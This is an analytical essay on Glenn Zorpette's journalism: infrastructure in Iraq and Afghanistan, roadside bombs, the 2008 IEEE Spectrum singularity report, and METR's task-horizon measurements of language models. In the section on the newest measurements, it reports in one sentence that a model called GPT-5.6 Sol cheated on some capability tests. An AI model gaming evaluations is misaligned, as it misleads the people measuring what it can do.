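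Later findings by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) support his criticism better than his remedy. In 2015 SIGAR raised concerns that Tarakhil was severely underused. In 2018 it blamed the Corps's mismanagement for leaving a power system in the north-east with no permanent connection to a source of electricity. Kabul's power supply did improve. In the World Bank's *Refurbished Network Brings Power to Kabul Residents* (2012), a young engineer there described nearly round-the-clock power by late 2012, up from three or four hours every second night. The World Bank had helped to pay for the project it was praising, but the improvement is still a reason not to treat the whole Afghan effort as a failure.

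Zorpette concluded that officials in both Iraq and Afghanistan made the mistake of buying generators without a reliable supply of affordable fuel. In Iraq the fuel was often nearby, but it was hard to get two ministries and their American advisers to connect it to the generators. Afghanistan had to truck in its diesel, so imported electricity made more sense for Kabul. In 2011 he was also much more willing to blame a single agency, which is the weaker part of his argument.

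### Roadside bombs

The January 2008 trip to Iraq also seems to have produced two articles on roadside bombs, which the military calls improvised explosive devices. Zorpette spent a month in the country, joined several bomb-disposal teams and went on two missions, according to Newswise's *Bomb Squad Diary*. *Bomb squad diary* (Zorpette, 2008) opens on the edge of Tikrit, where soldiers have stopped a supply convoy and a line of Iraqi traffic several kilometres long while a team works. The drivers are irritated, since a bomb can close a road for an afternoon even if it hurts nobody.

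The other article, *Countering IEDS* (Zorpette, 2008), appeared in September, three months after the magazine's report on the singularity, and covered what the money had achieved. It described the most intensive American programme of military technology development in at least a decade. Spending had passed $13 billion in five years, and the bombs had become less effective. In 2003 almost every attack caused a casualty, but by 2008 it took about six attacks to cause one, according to figures in IEEE Spectrum (2008).

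The recent figures came from the organization spending the money, which had an obvious interest in showing progress. They also did not separate the effect of new equipment from that of better training and intelligence, or of changes among the insurgents. Zorpette credited heavier armour with some of the improvement, but he wrote that the answers were "elusive" on how much technology had contributed overall and whether the money had been well spent.

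## The 2008 special report on the singularity and his later writing on AI

In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Its articles, about ten in all, discussed whether machines would soon outthink people and what might happen if they did. Zorpette, then the magazine's executive editor, wrote the four-page introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*.

It is less clear how much of the rest was his work. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), a contents list from that May, credits him only with the introduction and says "the editors" invited the authors. Zorpette wrote that "we" invited them. An executive editor would normally have a large say in such a project, but neither account specifies which editor chose which authors.

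### The authors

Zorpette wrote that the editors looked for people who had done impressive work on the subjects involved, and that only a few of those they found had publicly embraced or rejected the singularity.

Several contributors to the report wrote about minds and brains. John Horgan, a science journalist who had written a book on how the mind resists explanation, stressed how intricate the brain is. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought a machine could someday be conscious and proposed a way to tell if one was. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected people and machines to become more like each other. Sally Adee, a journalism intern at the magazine, reported on an attempt to map the brain in enough detail to re-create it.

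The economist Robin Hanson described how people could lose their jobs to machines no smarter than they are, if the machines were cheap enough. Richard Jones, a nanotechnology researcher, argued that the tiny medical robots in many singularity predictions would violate the laws of physics. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the habit of assuming that past growth will continue, and Bill Arnold, a semiconductor researcher, also criticized parts of the singularity vision. The report ended with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay, according to Zorpette, launched the modern singularity movement.

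Most of these authors turned out to be sceptics. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Geraci (2010) counts only Hanson and Vinge as supporters. Geraci lists Horgan and Nordmann as opposed to all talk of a singularity, and Adee, Brooks, Jones and Zorpette as thinking the idea enormously premature.

Zorpette attacked the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil most directly, but the introduction does not name Kurzweil among the report's authors. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* did list him as one. Leaving him out weakened the report, because Vinge was not the main advocate of living forever and had no particular reason to defend it.

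Every January in those years, *Spectrum* picked some technology projects that it expected to succeed and others that it expected to fail. Zorpette's "Why losers?" appeared in the January 2008 issue. Readers could soon check these predictions, since a new product usually sells or fails within a few years, but they would have to wait decades to check a verdict on the singularity.

### The argument of "Waiting for the Rapture"

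Zorpette begins with the ancient wish to escape death. He writes that many believers in the singularity expect that they will not have to die, because they think computers will be able to hold a person's consciousness within a few decades. This idea, known as mind uploading, is why some people call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks".

Zorpette accepts more of the singularity idea than his mocking tone suggests. He thinks the brain is a very powerful and very odd computer, and that a machine will eventually reproduce everything the brain does, including consciousness. He also expects computers to become "really and truly ridiculously powerful" and electronics to begin merging with biology.

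He rejects the timetable. He argues that people obsessed with their own mortality need conscious machines within about 25 years, and that expecting them that soon greatly overestimates the speed of technical progress. He mentions 400 years only as an example of a date too distant to interest these people, not as a forecast. He doesn't believe that anyone now alive will escape death by uploading, and he dismisses Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely.

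None of this establishes when machines will become more intelligent than people, which is how he defines the start of the singularity, and he gives no date for it. He acknowledges that some versions of the idea leave out immortality but says very little about them.

Zorpette gives the danger from AI one sentence, in which he credits science-fiction writers with scenarios where people become the prey of intelligent machines. This was a significant omission, because the worry was already part of the movement he was describing. Vinge's 1993 essay had discussed human extinction as a possible result.

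### How well the argument holds up

Zorpette asks why a "mere journalist" should question Kurzweil, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." That answer gives no reason to a reader who doesn't already agree. He then mentions wild extrapolations and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but gives no example of either. The singularity essay has no calculation like the one he made in Iraq two years earlier, when he worked out how many tanker-loads of diesel the turbines needed each day.

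His point about the fear of death is better. It's a good reason to look hard at a forecast that falls within the forecaster's own lifetime, but it can't show that the forecast is false. A patient who badly wants a drug to work may overrate it, and the drug may still work.

His strongest argument is the complexity of the brain. Zorpette writes that Horgan, Koch, Tononi and Adee agree that what scientists know about how the brain creates consciousness "adds up to almost nothing". To upload a mind, engineers would have to know which details of a brain matter and then record them all from one particular person. It was reasonable to doubt that they would manage this by 2033, and nobody is close to it now.

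The same argument is much weaker against machine intelligence. Zorpette treats the conscious machine as central to every version of the singularity, but a machine could do a scientist's work without being conscious or resembling a brain. Hanson's scenario only requires machines cheap and capable enough to replace workers. So Zorpette's best argument applies to the version of the singularity he found silliest and does little to refute the others.

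He also moves quickly over some philosophy. He writes that no one thinks consciousness arises from anything other than biological processes in the brain, but some philosophers do think so. Even if a computer could simulate every process in a brain, the simulation might not feel anything.

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, gave the kind of example the introduction lacked. In 2002, people could use their brain signals to send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this growth that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took great concentration, and that removing this limit would require a far better understanding of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

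He was less convincing when he argued that technological progress had not accelerated at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics arrive, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered less. Readers who commented on the article in 2009 pointed out that the comparison depended on which inventions he chose, and one posted a very long list of newer ones. A more important objection from the same reader, which also applies to Zorpette's essay, was that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and what matters is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself.

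### Replies from Vinge, Kurzweil and others

Vinge described five routes to a singularity and thought that any of them could happen by 2030, according to Gizmodo. Researchers might create superhuman AI, connect people's minds to computers or improve the brain biologically. The internet and its users, or a worldwide network of tiny processors, might also become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. None of the five routes requires uploading a mind.

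He also thought that a research group's experiment might finally work and transform the world "in just a matter of hours". He based this partly on Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and partly on the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings far faster than other animals. Neither comparison supports a transformation within hours, because the worm spread by copying itself without becoming smarter, and humans took many thousands of years to dominate the planet. Still, he offered a mechanism that readers could examine, and Zorpette doesn't address it in his introduction.

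According to Geraci's summary, Kurzweil generally answers doubts like these by saying that sceptics think of history as a straight line, when technology grows exponentially. This is a fair reply to people who judge the next 25 years by the last 25, but not to Zorpette, who already expected enormous growth in computing power. His doubt was about understanding the brain, and faster computers help with that only if scientists know what to look for.

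The blog post *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008) complained that many of the contributors scorned immortality, uploading and runaway AI, which the blogger considered emotional distractions from the real issues. He preferred to define the singularity as the time beyond which nobody can usefully predict what society will be like, which he put at about 2050. In its post *Singularity Watch*, First Things, a magazine about religion and public life, was "almost pleased" to see the scepticism and quoted Zorpette's line about everyone knowing that Kurzweil was wrong.

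Geraci took the comparison with religion more seriously than Zorpette had. He argued that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Like the ancient believers, they feel trapped by the limits of the present world and expect a perfected one soon, in which people will have new and better bodies. But Geraci said the resemblance doesn't settle whether their predictions are accurate, while Zorpette's essay tends to treat it as if it did.

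Zorpette had complained that respectful articles in the science press were giving the singularity credibility. Geraci thought that *Spectrum*, with a circulation of more than 385,000, had also given it credibility despite its scepticism, because a special report showed that its editors considered the subject worth debating. Geraci is probably right, but ignoring the singularity would have left the subject to the credulous articles.

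### From the brain to language models

Zorpette returned to forecasting in June 2014 with a column called "The pitfalls of prediction". His next major piece on AI was "Can we copy the brain?", which introduced another special report in June 2017.

The 2017 essay described machines as future "intellectual partners". This hope is more practical than the 2008 hope for a conscious machine, since a partner only has to be useful. Koch and Tononi wrote for the magazine again, on how to recognize a conscious machine. This time Kurzweil also took part, and he and Brooks were among the experts *Spectrum* asked when machines would match human intelligence. The headline summarized their answers as right around the corner or hundreds of years away.

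In July 2025 Zorpette wrote a short article, "Large language models are improving exponentially", which Telkom University (2025) reproduces. It covers a study by Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley, California, nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. The study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

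METR calls this length the time horizon, or task horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

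p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent task horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour one.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can work. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

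The best models had a horizon of roughly one hour in early 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, a little more than seven doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach that horizon in just over four years. This is the basis for the article's statement that by 2030 the most advanced models should be able to complete month-long software tasks with a 50 percent success rate, perhaps in days or even hours.

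Zorpette's examples of such tasks include starting a company and writing a novel. These go well beyond the evidence, because METR's tests had clear instructions and answers a computer could check, and nobody can score a novel that way. He does note in the article that models did worse on messier tasks, which are closer to real work.

He mostly reports the projection without endorsing it. He calls the findings "startling" and "stunning" and repeats the 2030 date without adding doubts, but he attributes both to METR. He ends with caveats from Megan Kinniment, a co-author of the study, who thought that AI could speed up its own development without causing explosive growth, and that shortages of hardware or robotics might hold it back. In an accompanying *Spectrum* interview, *LLM Benchmarking Shows Capabilities Doubling Every 7 Months* (2025), she added that longer tasks usually need more than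 50 percent reliability to be useful, and that METR had only extended a trend.

Zorpette joked that the idea of models improving themselves had "a certain singularity-robocalypse quality". In 2008 he had ridiculed people who extended curves into the future. The 2025 curve came with published data and a stated error rate, which is a good reason to take it more seriously, though it doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue.

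### The newest measurements

So far the growth has been faster than Zorpette reported. These are METR's estimates of the 50 percent horizon for some of the models released since his article:

| Model | Estimate published | 50 percent task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
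| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11 hours, but very uncertain |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would have been about seven hours by that date instead of forty. If the faster pace continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month around the middle of 2027, more than two years ahead of the date in Zorpette's article.

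The individual estimates are less reliable than the trend. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated on some tests. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust.

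Independent analysts have also checked the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve a model's horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the horizon is therefore not a doubling of ability, although *Spectrum*'s headline described it as one.

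These tests also differ from ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Naam estimated the projected horizons from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss. It supports Kinniment's warning that the practical effects might be smaller than the curve suggests.

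These results are about what models can do, so they don't affect Zorpette's doubts about uploading or conscious machines. But they show that engineers could build very capable machines without first explaining the brain, a possibility he barely considered in his 2008 essay. He was still publishing a month after the 2025 article, but it is unclear whether he has written about AI since.
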